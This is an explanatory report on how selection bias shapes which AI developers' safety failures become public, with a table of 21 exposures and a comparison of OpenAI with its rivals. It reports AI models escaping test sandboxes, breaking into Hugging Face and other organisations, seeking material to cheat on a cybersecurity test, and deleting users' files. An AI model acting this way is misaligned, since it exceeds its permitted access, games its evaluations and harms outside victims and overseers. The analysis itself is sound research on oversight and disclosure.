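# Selection bias in which AI developer safety shortfalls become public

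## How can the public record of AI safety failures be biased?

The public record of AI safety failures consists of the news reports, court filings, research findings, database entries and company statements from which outsiders learn that an AI developer has fallen short on safety. Cases enter the record because an employee talks, a victim complains, a researcher checks a claim or a company decides to publish, not because someone inspects every company. These sources are far more likely to expose failures at some companies, and some kinds of failure, than others. The number of known cases therefore depends on both how developers behave and how visible their behaviour is, and the count alone cannot separate the two.

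### What developers publish, and why outsiders want to check it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These definitions may change, because the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether they still fit.

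These companies publish three main kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out how the company will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. A system card accompanies a particular model and summarises the company's tests of it and their results. An incident report describes something that went wrong.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new model, a "transparency report", which can be a system card. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. The definition of such an incident is also narrow, since three of its four categories require actual death, injury or catastrophic damage. The incident reports that the public can read are therefore usually ones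 that companies chose to publish. New York and Illinois have passed companion laws. The Illinois law, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, is the only one in the United States that requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices (Dunne, 2026).

Outsiders want to check companies' safety claims because the companies hold most of the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California lets developers design their own precautions, since they have much of the technical expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. A developer promises precautions in its framework, but readers cannot see whether its staff followed them. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, and it lets companies redact passages to protect trade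 secrets or security.

Some of what AI developers do leaves hardly any trace outside the company. One example is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model for research, coding or testing before or without releasing it, so customers have no contact with the model. Another is security, especially the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone who has them run it. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, which shows how the model behaves but reveals little about how its developer secures its computers or uses unreleased models.

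### How a shortfall becomes public

A safety shortfall is a practice or event in which a developer falls short of its own safety commitments, a legal duty or a widely accepted standard. Skipping a promised test is a shortfall even if the model turns out to be harmless. Exposure is the moment a shortfall becomes public, and the exposure lag is the time from the start of the shortfall to its exposure. An exposure route is the way a shortfall becomes public, whether through an insider, an injured third party, an outside researcher, a court case, an official body or the developer's own report.

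One episode from July 2026 involved three of these routes. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. This was exposure by an injured third party, but it was incomplete because Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models had broken out of an isolated test environment and looked for material that would help them cheat on a cybersecurity test. An OpenAI employee then told Booth anonymously that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. This information came by the insider route, and it suggested a pattern of incidents rather than a single one.

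OpenAI's disclosure was a self-report, which is a developer's own publication of a shortfall, whether prompt or forced by someone else's discovery. OpenAI disclosed the incident after the victim had gone public, and published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. Anthropic had made its own self-report in April, after an internal deployment of its Mythos model gained unauthorised access. Booth writes that the company realised this when one of its researchers got an email from the model while having lunch in a park.

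Outside researchers can sometimes find a shortfall by noticing what is missing from a company's publications. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Court cases bring out a different kind of failure. After several people, many of them teenagers, confided in chatbots and later died by suicide, families filed wrongful-death suits alleging that the products lacked adequate safeguards. Those are also allegations, and a lawsuit can make a claim public long before anyone tests it.

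A safety failure could become public through official action, such as a penalty case brought by California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53. There is a precedent in self-driving cars, where regulators published investigation reports after an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian for the first time. Those reports contained technical detail that news coverage normally lacks. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) observe in *From Incidents to Insights* that no such reports exist for most failures in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers build largely from press articles.

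### The chain from event to publication

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when observed cases differ systematically from unobserved ones. If one country tests everybody with a cough for a disease and its neighbour tests only hospital patients, the first will report more cases even if infection is equally common in both. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from epidemiology for this reason. It describes the path into an incident database as a funnel with six filters, from detection of a harm to the database's own rules on scope. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the biases at each stage "compound multiplicatively".

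A shorter chain of events is enough to describe how a developer's safety shortfall becomes public. The shortfall happens, someone able to recognize it notices it, that person passes it on, and someone publishes it.

Those in a position to notice a safety failure may miss it or be unable to identify its source. Hugging Face saw the break-in and went to the police but could not name the culprit. OpenAI could have named it but was slow to look. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before the company noticed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The public might not have learned of any of this if the models had not attacked anyone outside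 the company.

Whether someone discloses a safety shortfall depends on who knows about it and what they risk by disclosing it. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. It does not list journalists, and it exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. An employee can therefore report a concern through the proper channel without the public learning of it.

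Dramatic harms are more likely to become public. According to Mengesha and colleagues, incident databases are most likely to record a sudden, novel and clearly AI-related harm to an articulate English-speaking victim. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly argues that databases are likely to miss slow harms such as emotional dependency, which seldom produce a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that these databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links more incidents to OpenAI than to any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet.

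The chain gives a simple formula:

expected public cases = shortfalls × P(noticed) × P(passed on, if noticed) × P(published, if passed on)

The exposure probability is the product of the three probabilities. It is the chance that a given shortfall becomes public within a stated period, such as a year. "Expected" means the average over many such periods.

Suppose two developers each have 10 safety shortfalls a year. At the first, people in a position to report shortfalls notice 80 percent of them and report a quarter of those, and the press publishes half of what is reported. That gives 10 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 public case a year. At the second, people notice half and report only 4 percent of those, and the press again publishes half. That gives 10 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.1 public cases a year, or one a decade. Someone who judged by the public record would conclude that the first developer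 behaves ten times worse, even though the two behave identically.

The factor of ten is the product of a factor of 1.6 from noticing and a factor of 6.25 from passing on. Publication contributes nothing. Modest differences at several steps can multiply into a large difference in the record without any cover-up.

The first developer in the example looks worse partly because its staff notice more problems, which is part of a safety team's job. If the second developer improved its monitoring to match the first's and changed nothing else, its public cases would rise by 60 percent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds this bias in real data, where the figures that companies disclose about abuse on their platforms rise with their investment in detection.

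The number of shortfalls is an imperfect measure of how careful a company is, because a company with more users has more occasions to fail. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations between chatbots and US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm went badly, meaning that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The number that went badly rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of such conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60 percent to a third. These are rough estimates, which extend OpenAI's published figures to every other chatbot. A search of the AI Incident Database for the same kind of case found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the twelve covered many cases, but a reader counting entries would have thought the problem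 had become six times worse, when the average conversation was probably getting safer.

### When the difference is real

Visibility does not necessarily explain every gap between companies' public records. In the table below, the second developer has the same public record in all three rows, but for a different reason in each.

| | Shortfalls a year | Exposure probability | Public cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
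| First developer | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second developer, if it behaves the same but is harder to see | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Second developer, if it behaves better and is equally visible | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second developer, if it behaves somewhat better and is somewhat harder to see | 4 | 0.025 | 0.1 |

Suppose one developer has ten publicly known safety shortfalls a year and another has one. If the second developer really has only one, calling the gap "media bias" excuses the first and denies the second credit for its care. The ratio of public cases equals the ratio of actual shortfalls times the ratio of their probabilities of exposure. Bias therefore explains the whole tenfold gap only if the first developer's shortfalls are ten times as likely to become public. If good evidence showed they were at most four times as likely, the first developer must have at least two and a half times as many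 shortfalls.

Statisticians have formal versions of this reasoning. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends the kind of bounds that the economist Charles Manski developed, which give the range of true values consistent with the data and widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose at most 90 percent of the first developer's shortfalls stay hidden, and at most 99 percent of the second's. The first then has between 1 and 10 shortfalls a year and the second between 0.1 and 10, so nobody can tell which has more. If instead at most 80 percent of the second's stay hidden, its range shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.5, and the first developer has more whatever the exact figures. The paper also suggests the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain an association. For a tenfold risk ratio, the E-value is 10 +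 √(10 × 9), or about 19.5. It addresses confounding more than missing cases, so the bounds fit this problem better.

Another way to handle this bias is to compare a company with its own past. Mengesha and colleagues note that a constant bias cancels out of a trend. If the probability that a shortfall becomes public stays the same, a doubling of public cases indicates a doubling of shortfalls. But that probability may change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two reasons media-based counts drift: more public attention brings more reports, and individual incidents become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine.

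All of these methods need an estimate of the exposure probability, which the public record cannot supply because it lacks the hidden cases. The most direct source would be systematic verification, which covers every developer and topic by a known procedure, so that finding nothing is informative. An auditor who asked every company the same questions, with the same access to its files, would largely set in advance the chance of noticing a shortfall, which now depends on who happens to be looking.

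## Which companies and which failures make up the public record?

No official body publishes a list of AI developers' safety shortfalls, so anyone studying the pattern has to use collections that others built for their own purposes. The biggest collections record harm that AI has done, so they leave out most broken promises and skipped tests.

### The existing collections

The AI Incident Database depends heavily on what its contributors happen to read. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors submit articles they come across. The editors also search for cases. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of faked election videos in Kosovo prompted a search through older local coverage. About 15 of the 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country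 of fewer than two million people. That proportion reflects the search, not Kosovo's share of the world's AI incidents, and Atherton also warns against treating clusters around particular companies as evidence of their share of incidents.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection that software compiles automatically from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, and OpenAI's language models then sort the events into "incidents" (actual harm), "hazards" (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same affair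 can become a separate entry. This probably inflates the totals of companies whose troubles stay in the news for months.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, which drew on both collections and a third repository called AIAAIC, found that all three rely predominantly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. The monitor's news supplier processes more than 150,000 English articles a day, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and concluded that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared English-language coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa and found that the press in each country prioritised different AI risks.

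The rules on scope probably matter as much as the language. The AI Incident Database accepts only alleged harms and near harms that an AI system helped to cause. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns editors against recording an event merely because an AI company is involved. The database would therefore usually not list a company for skipping a promised safety test or threatening departing staff. The OECD's "hazard" category is looser. It includes an entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026), on OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to dissolve its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and give the work to other groups.

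*The OpenAI Files* covers broken promises at only one company. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it in June 2025 while OpenAI was trying to change its corporate structure, which both groups opposed. The announcement, Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), describes more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The material falls under four headings: the restructuring, the integrity of chief executive Sam Altman, conflicts of interest, and transparency and safety. Nolan (2025) points out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that news outlets had already published much of it over the years.

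A dossier like this can show that OpenAI fell short many times, but not that it fell short more often than Google, because nobody spent a year assembling the equivalent on Google. After sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to adopt policies for evaluating dangerous capabilities, The Midas Project also built a tracker, which is better suited to comparison because it applies the same question to all sixteen.

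### Twenty-one exposures

Seeing broken promises and harms side by side requires combining these collections with press reports. The table below includes a case if it first became public between January 2024 and November 2026, if a company that trains frontier models is responsible, and if someone has described a specific practice or event that would be a safety shortfall if the account is right. Repeated reports of one practice share a row. Some rows describe allegations that the company disputes.

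"Commitment" covers missing safety documents, including some that were customary in the industry but not explicitly promised. "Outside researcher" covers anyone who worked from public material, including journalists, users and rivals. "Unclear" means the incident database does not record who first came forward. The database has fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system, but none for how the failure became public.

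| Exposed | Developer | What became public | Kind | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Exit agreements that put leavers' equity at risk if they criticised the company | Treatment of staff | Insider |
| July 2024 | Anthropic | Severance agreements that barred some leavers from criticising the company | Treatment of staff | Insider |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | A 2023 intrusion that the company had not announced | Security | Insider |
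| July 2024 | OpenAI | Safety tests of GPT-4o squeezed into about a week | Testing | Insider |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations unencrypted | Security | Outside researcher |
| Nov 2024 | Google | Gemini told a student to die | Product harm | Injured third party |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | A database containing users' chats left open to the internet | Security | Outside researcher |
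| April 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro released without safety documentation | Commitment | Outside researcher |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.1 released without a system card | Commitment | Outside researcher |
| July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 released without a safety report | Commitment | Outside researcher |
| Aug 2025 | Meta | Guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children | Product harm | Insider |
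| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides | Product harm | Court case |
| Early 2026 | xAI | Grok generated images when users asked it to "unredact" photos of women and children | Product harm | Outside researcher |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Police not told of violent conversations before a school shooting in Canada | Product harm | Unclear |
| March 2026 | Meta | Advice from an internal AI agent exposed sensitive data to staff | Internal deployment | Unclear |
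| April 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos gained unauthorised access during internal use | Internal deployment | Self-report |
| May 2026 | Meta | AI support bot enabled takeovers of Instagram accounts | Security | Unclear |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Models under test broke into Hugging Face | Internal deployment | Injured third party |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 deleted users' files and databases | Product harm | Injured third party |
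| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude broke into three organisations during tests | Internal deployment | Self-report |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Models allegedly released without promised risk assessments | Commitment | Outside researcher |

The rows on the Mac app and the Canadian shooting come from the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page. Atherton's roundup lists the two Meta cases of 2026 and the Grok images. The file deletions appear in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The other rows come mainly from press reports and the companies' publications.

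OpenAI accounts for ten of the 21 rows. Anthropic and Meta have three each, Google and xAI have two each, and DeepSeek, the only Chinese company, has one. Product harm is the most common kind of shortfall, with six rows. Security, internal deployment and commitments have four each, treatment of staff has two, and testing has one.

Outsiders working from public material exposed seven of the cases, insiders five, injured third parties three, developers themselves two and a court case one, with three unclear. Each route tends to expose a different kind of failure. Outsiders exposed all four broken commitments, because anyone who looks for a missing document can see that it is missing. Insiders exposed both cases about treatment of staff and the only one about rushed testing, failures that leave little trace outside the company. Both self-reports came from Anthropic. Self-reporting is also rare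 among listed companies, which reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* matched to securities filings.

No official body was the first to expose any of the 21 cases. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests (eSecurity Planet, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, 2026). The table leaves this out because the institute had itself allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, which makes it hard to call the result a shortfall by the developers.

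Two other well-known disputes are missing because they are not mainly about safety, though a different compiler might include both. One is former OpenAI researcher Suchir Balaji's claim, summarised by Fortune (2024), that the company broke copyright law when it trained its models. The other is Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fake accounts to extract training data from Claude, which the OECD's monitor lists as *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Mass Data Theft via Fake Accounts* (2026).

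Choices like these are the main reason not to rely on the exact numbers. The table covers only a selection of cases, and it reflects the coverage habits of the English-language press. Splitting cases by victim would barely change OpenAI's share. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for two victims of GPT-5.6's deletions, and Anthropic's July disclosure covered three victims. Counting each victim separately would give OpenAI 11 of 24 rows instead of 10 of 21. The choice of which cases to include matters more. On a plain reading of the AI Incident Database's rules, at least eight of the 21 cases would not qualify as incidents: the four missing documents, the two sets of exit terms, the rushed tests and the unannounced intrusion. Five of those eight are OpenAI's.

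### Three failures involving released products

Three of the cases at OpenAI's Western competitors concern products that the public could already use, but fully exposing one of these cases still required a leaked document.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a set of internal rules at Meta called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025), the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false claims about a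 public figure if a disclaimer said the claims were untrue.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, reports that the company removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. That is hard to reconcile with the document's record that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Stone also said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to provide the updated version.

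People outside Meta already knew part of this. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, and a parents' group had issued a warning in April. Anyone with an account could have run that kind of test. Such tests couldn't establish whether the chatbots were malfunctioning or following the rules, but the document did. Reuters did not identify who supplied it, but that person almost certainly had access to internal papers. The reporting also drew on people who described meetings with senior executives. Two of them said, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for moving too cautiously.

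After the leak, US senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft and final version of the rules, along with an account of who approved them and how long they had been in effect (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers.

The Google case became public without a leak. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card, Google's term for a system card. The company had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on significant new models, and it was one of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul pledge. Journalists noticed the gap within days. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety but considered the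 release experimental, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. By the time she spoke, people with free Gemini accounts could use the model, so the experimental label meant little in practice.

Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and a fuller one at the end of the month. Outside experts complained that the first card contained too little information to judge whether Google had kept its promises. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul pledge. Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, arguing that the model was not at the frontier and didn't need one.

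xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went longer without a report. It launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published a model card on August 20, six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission in public within days of the launch. They worked for competitors, but their claim was easy for anyone to check. An adviser to xAI, Dan Hendrycks, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It had not published the results.

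His reply shows the limit of what readers can learn from a missing document. They could see that xAI had not reported its tests, but not whether the tests were thorough or what they had found. By contrast, OpenAI did publish a system card for GPT-4o, but the public only learned that staff had rushed the testing because some of them talked to a newspaper.

### Does exposure concentrate on OpenAI?

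OpenAI accounts for just under half of the cases in the table, and a few borderline rows can't explain a share that large. To bring it down to a quarter, a compiler would have to find 19 more cases at other companies and none at OpenAI. Someone who searched for cases at Google or Meta as hard as the two watchdogs searched for cases at OpenAI might find that many, so OpenAI's lead partly reflects how hard people searched.

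The incident databases show the same result, but less strongly. *Whose Risks Count?* places OpenAI second, behind Google's parent, Alphabet. Among companies not registered with the US securities regulator, OpenAI is first, followed by TikTok, Anthropic and X. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, puts OpenAI first with 14 percent and Meta second with 10 percent of incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers. It lists the developer as unknown in almost half of all incidents. This probably favours companies whose products people don't recognise, since people who have talked to ChatGPT know its name, but victims of faked videos seldom learn which tool made them.

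These totals also count incidents, which are not the same as safety shortfalls. Alphabet's total includes accidents involving its Waymo robotaxis, which appear in at least six of the new entries in Atherton's roundup. Many of the incidents in OpenAI's total concern what a user did, such as consulting ChatGPT before stabbing pupils at a school in Finland. ChatGPT's involvement in such an incident does not establish whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

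OpenAI's share of the cases has also varied over time. It accounts for four of the six that became public in 2024, two of the six in 2025 and four of the nine in 2026. Three of its four cases from 2024 came from insiders, within about three months of one another. From 2025 on, its share is six of 15, or 40 percent. These numbers are so small that one more employee disclosing failures at another company would have changed OpenAI's share noticeably.

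Anthropic became much more prominent in the public record in July 2026 because it reviewed its own test runs. It examined 141,006 of them after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune (2026). It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed. Those two cases might never have become public without the review.

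The table contains one case from the period since August 2026, the Midas Project's allegation about OpenAI's missing risk assessments. The AI Incident Database has since added an entry on an OpenAI research agent that reportedly compromised one of the company's own chip-design servers. These two cases are too few to show whether later incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google have begun to make the record more balanced across companies.

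## Why does OpenAI figure more than other Western developers?

OpenAI accounts for ten of the 21 exposures listed above, more than three times as many as any other company. At least seven explanations are plausible. Each also implies something about Anthropic, Google (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, so those four companies' records provide a rough test of each.

### Seven explanations and what they predict

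The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI behaves worse than its competitors. Another is that it is bigger and more famous. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users who could be harmed, and a story about it interests more readers than a story about Grok.

OpenAI also made unusually explicit promises. It began as a nonprofit devoted to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do anything a human can. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) argues that this left OpenAI more open to criticism than Google or Meta. In 2025, twelve former employees sought to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Fortune, they accused it of betraying the mission that had attracted them.

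People who join a company for its mission may be quick to complain if they think it has changed, and many of OpenAI's safety staff left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on long-term risks had left (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on control of superhuman AI, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

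Lawsuits could also matter, because they can force a company to hand over internal papers. Personal ties could matter too, because many safety researchers move between AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits, and they know people who can judge a worrying document or pass it to a reporter. The last explanation is candour, because a developer that tests and publishes more gives its critics more to work with.

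| Explanation | Prediction for the other four | Fit with the 21 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Worse conduct | They do better even on things anyone can check | Partial |
| Size | Google and Meta come close to OpenAI | Poor |
| Fame | All four trail, since none has a chatbot as well known as ChatGPT | Good |
| Founding promises | Anthropic comes close to OpenAI, and Meta trails | Poor |
| Departures of safety staff | Few insiders speak until safety staff leave in numbers | Good for 2024 only |
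| Court disclosure | Other companies with big lawsuits also have many cases | Poor |
| Ties to nonprofits and reporters | Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead Meta and xAI | Poor |
| Candour | Anthropic comes first and xAI last | Poor |

The table splits size from fame because they make different predictions.

### What the comparison rules out

OpenAI's lead comes from several exposure routes, so an explanation that works through only one route cannot account for all of it. Departures and personal ties work mainly through insiders, who exposed three of OpenAI's ten cases and one each at Anthropic and Meta. If insiders had exposed only one case at OpenAI too, the company would still have eight of 19 cases, or 42 percent instead of 48. OpenAI also has three of the seven cases that outsiders found in public material and two of the three that injured third parties exposed.

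Musk's lawsuit fails this test because none of the 21 cases became public through it. The one case that came from a court, ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides, arose from different suits. Musk's suit did reveal a great deal about how OpenAI's leaders treated one another. For example, testimony made public in November 2025 described a 52-page memo in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever accused chief executive Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. Other developers have also had to hand over embarrassing documents in court. Copyright suits revealed that Meta and Anthropic had downloaded pirated books to train their models.

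Anthropic has three cases, and it reported two of them itself. Its founding promises and personal ties would both suggest a longer list. People who had left OpenAI founded it, partly because of safety concerns, and its staff belong to the same circle of researchers and nonprofits. Those ties did expose the third case, its severance agreements, which came to light on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. But they may also keep problems from becoming public, if people who trust Anthropic's leaders complain to them privately. This is a guess that the public record cannot confirm.

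People may care more about a promise once they think a company has abandoned it. OpenAI spent 2024 and 2025 trying to loosen its nonprofit's control over its business, a plan that *The OpenAI Files* opposed. Anthropic has done nothing comparable for its critics to oppose.

Size does not explain the difference well either. Meta said in May 2025 that its AI assistant had a billion monthly users, more than OpenAI claimed for ChatGPT at the time, and Google is a far larger company than OpenAI. Many of Meta's users came across the assistant in WhatsApp or Instagram and probably asked it little, so the user count overstates how often it could do harm. Even so, if size alone explained the difference, Meta and Google should have more than five cases between them.

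Fame is a more plausible explanation by that comparison, since it can influence reporters, lawyers, watchdogs and victims. But some evidence suggests it isn't the full explanation. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in August 2024 to about 800 million in October 2025, yet OpenAI's share of the cases fell from 2024 to 2025. Staff departures explain that timing more easily, because the insider cases of 2024 came soon after Sutskever and Leike resigned.

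### The candour effect

System cards provide the clearest examples of candour making a company look bad. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, in 1.5 percent of runs of a test designed to provoke bad behaviour. A reporter could easily turn that figure into an alarming headline, but couldn't do the same to a developer that never runs such a test or keeps the result to itself.

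The figure does not show that Claude is more likely to escape than a competitor's model. A rate from a test built to provoke escapes also differs from the rate in ordinary use, and two companies' tests may differ too much for their published rates to be compared. The result is not a safety shortfall in itself, since system cards are meant to report such findings.

Self-reporting makes OpenAI's lead in the 21 cases smaller. Only two cases first became public because the developer disclosed them voluntarily, and both are Anthropic's. Without them, OpenAI would still have ten of the remaining 19 cases, and Anthropic would have one. This counts against the argument that OpenAI only looks worse because it is more open.

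OpenAI does suffer indirectly from being candid about its commitments, because a detailed public promise tells outsiders exactly what to check. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, so the Midas Project could allege in September 2026 that they were missing. A developer with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse. Google's earlier promises exposed it to criticism in the same way when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

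### How much is conduct?

The best way to separate a company's conduct from its visibility is to compare shortfalls that outsiders could spot about equally well at any company. Missing safety documents come close, because anyone can look for them. OpenAI has two of the four cases, Google and xAI have one each, and Anthropic and Meta have none. On this evidence OpenAI behaves worse than Anthropic but not clearly worse than Google or xAI, particularly because its frequent releases give it more chances to miss a document. Fame still distorts the comparison a little, because people are more likely to check well-known companies.

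Conduct can also be compared where two companies did something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both used agreements that stopped some former staff from criticising them. Anthropic put its terms in severance agreements, which offer departing staff money. OpenAI threatened to take away shares that staff had already earned, which is plainly worse.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its own test runs for break-ins after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and published what it found. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with two co-authors, reports that OpenAI's agents had meanwhile reached a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies. OpenAI kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman said the company had "not been as fast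 as we would have liked". Koch campaigns for whistleblowers and is not neutral, but the order of events supports the view that OpenAI was slower to disclose than Anthropic. The 21 cases include no comparable disclosure from Google, Meta or xAI.

Fame, the departures of 2024 and a real difference in conduct could therefore all contribute to OpenAI's higher count, though their shares are unknown. OpenAI has 3.3 times as many cases as Anthropic or Meta. If its fame made each of its shortfalls twice as likely to become public, it would still have about 1.7 times as many shortfalls as either. Fame would have to make exposure more than three times as likely to explain the whole gap, and nobody has measured its effect.

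### How OpenAI's former staff became free to criticise it

The insider cases of 2024 began in May, when Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For some people these shares were worth millions of dollars, according to The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024). The terms also barred people from mentioning that the agreement existed, which helped keep the practice hidden.

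Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After Vox's report, OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity and would not. It removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature.

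On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- a culture that lets staff criticise the company openly while protecting trade secrets
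- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed

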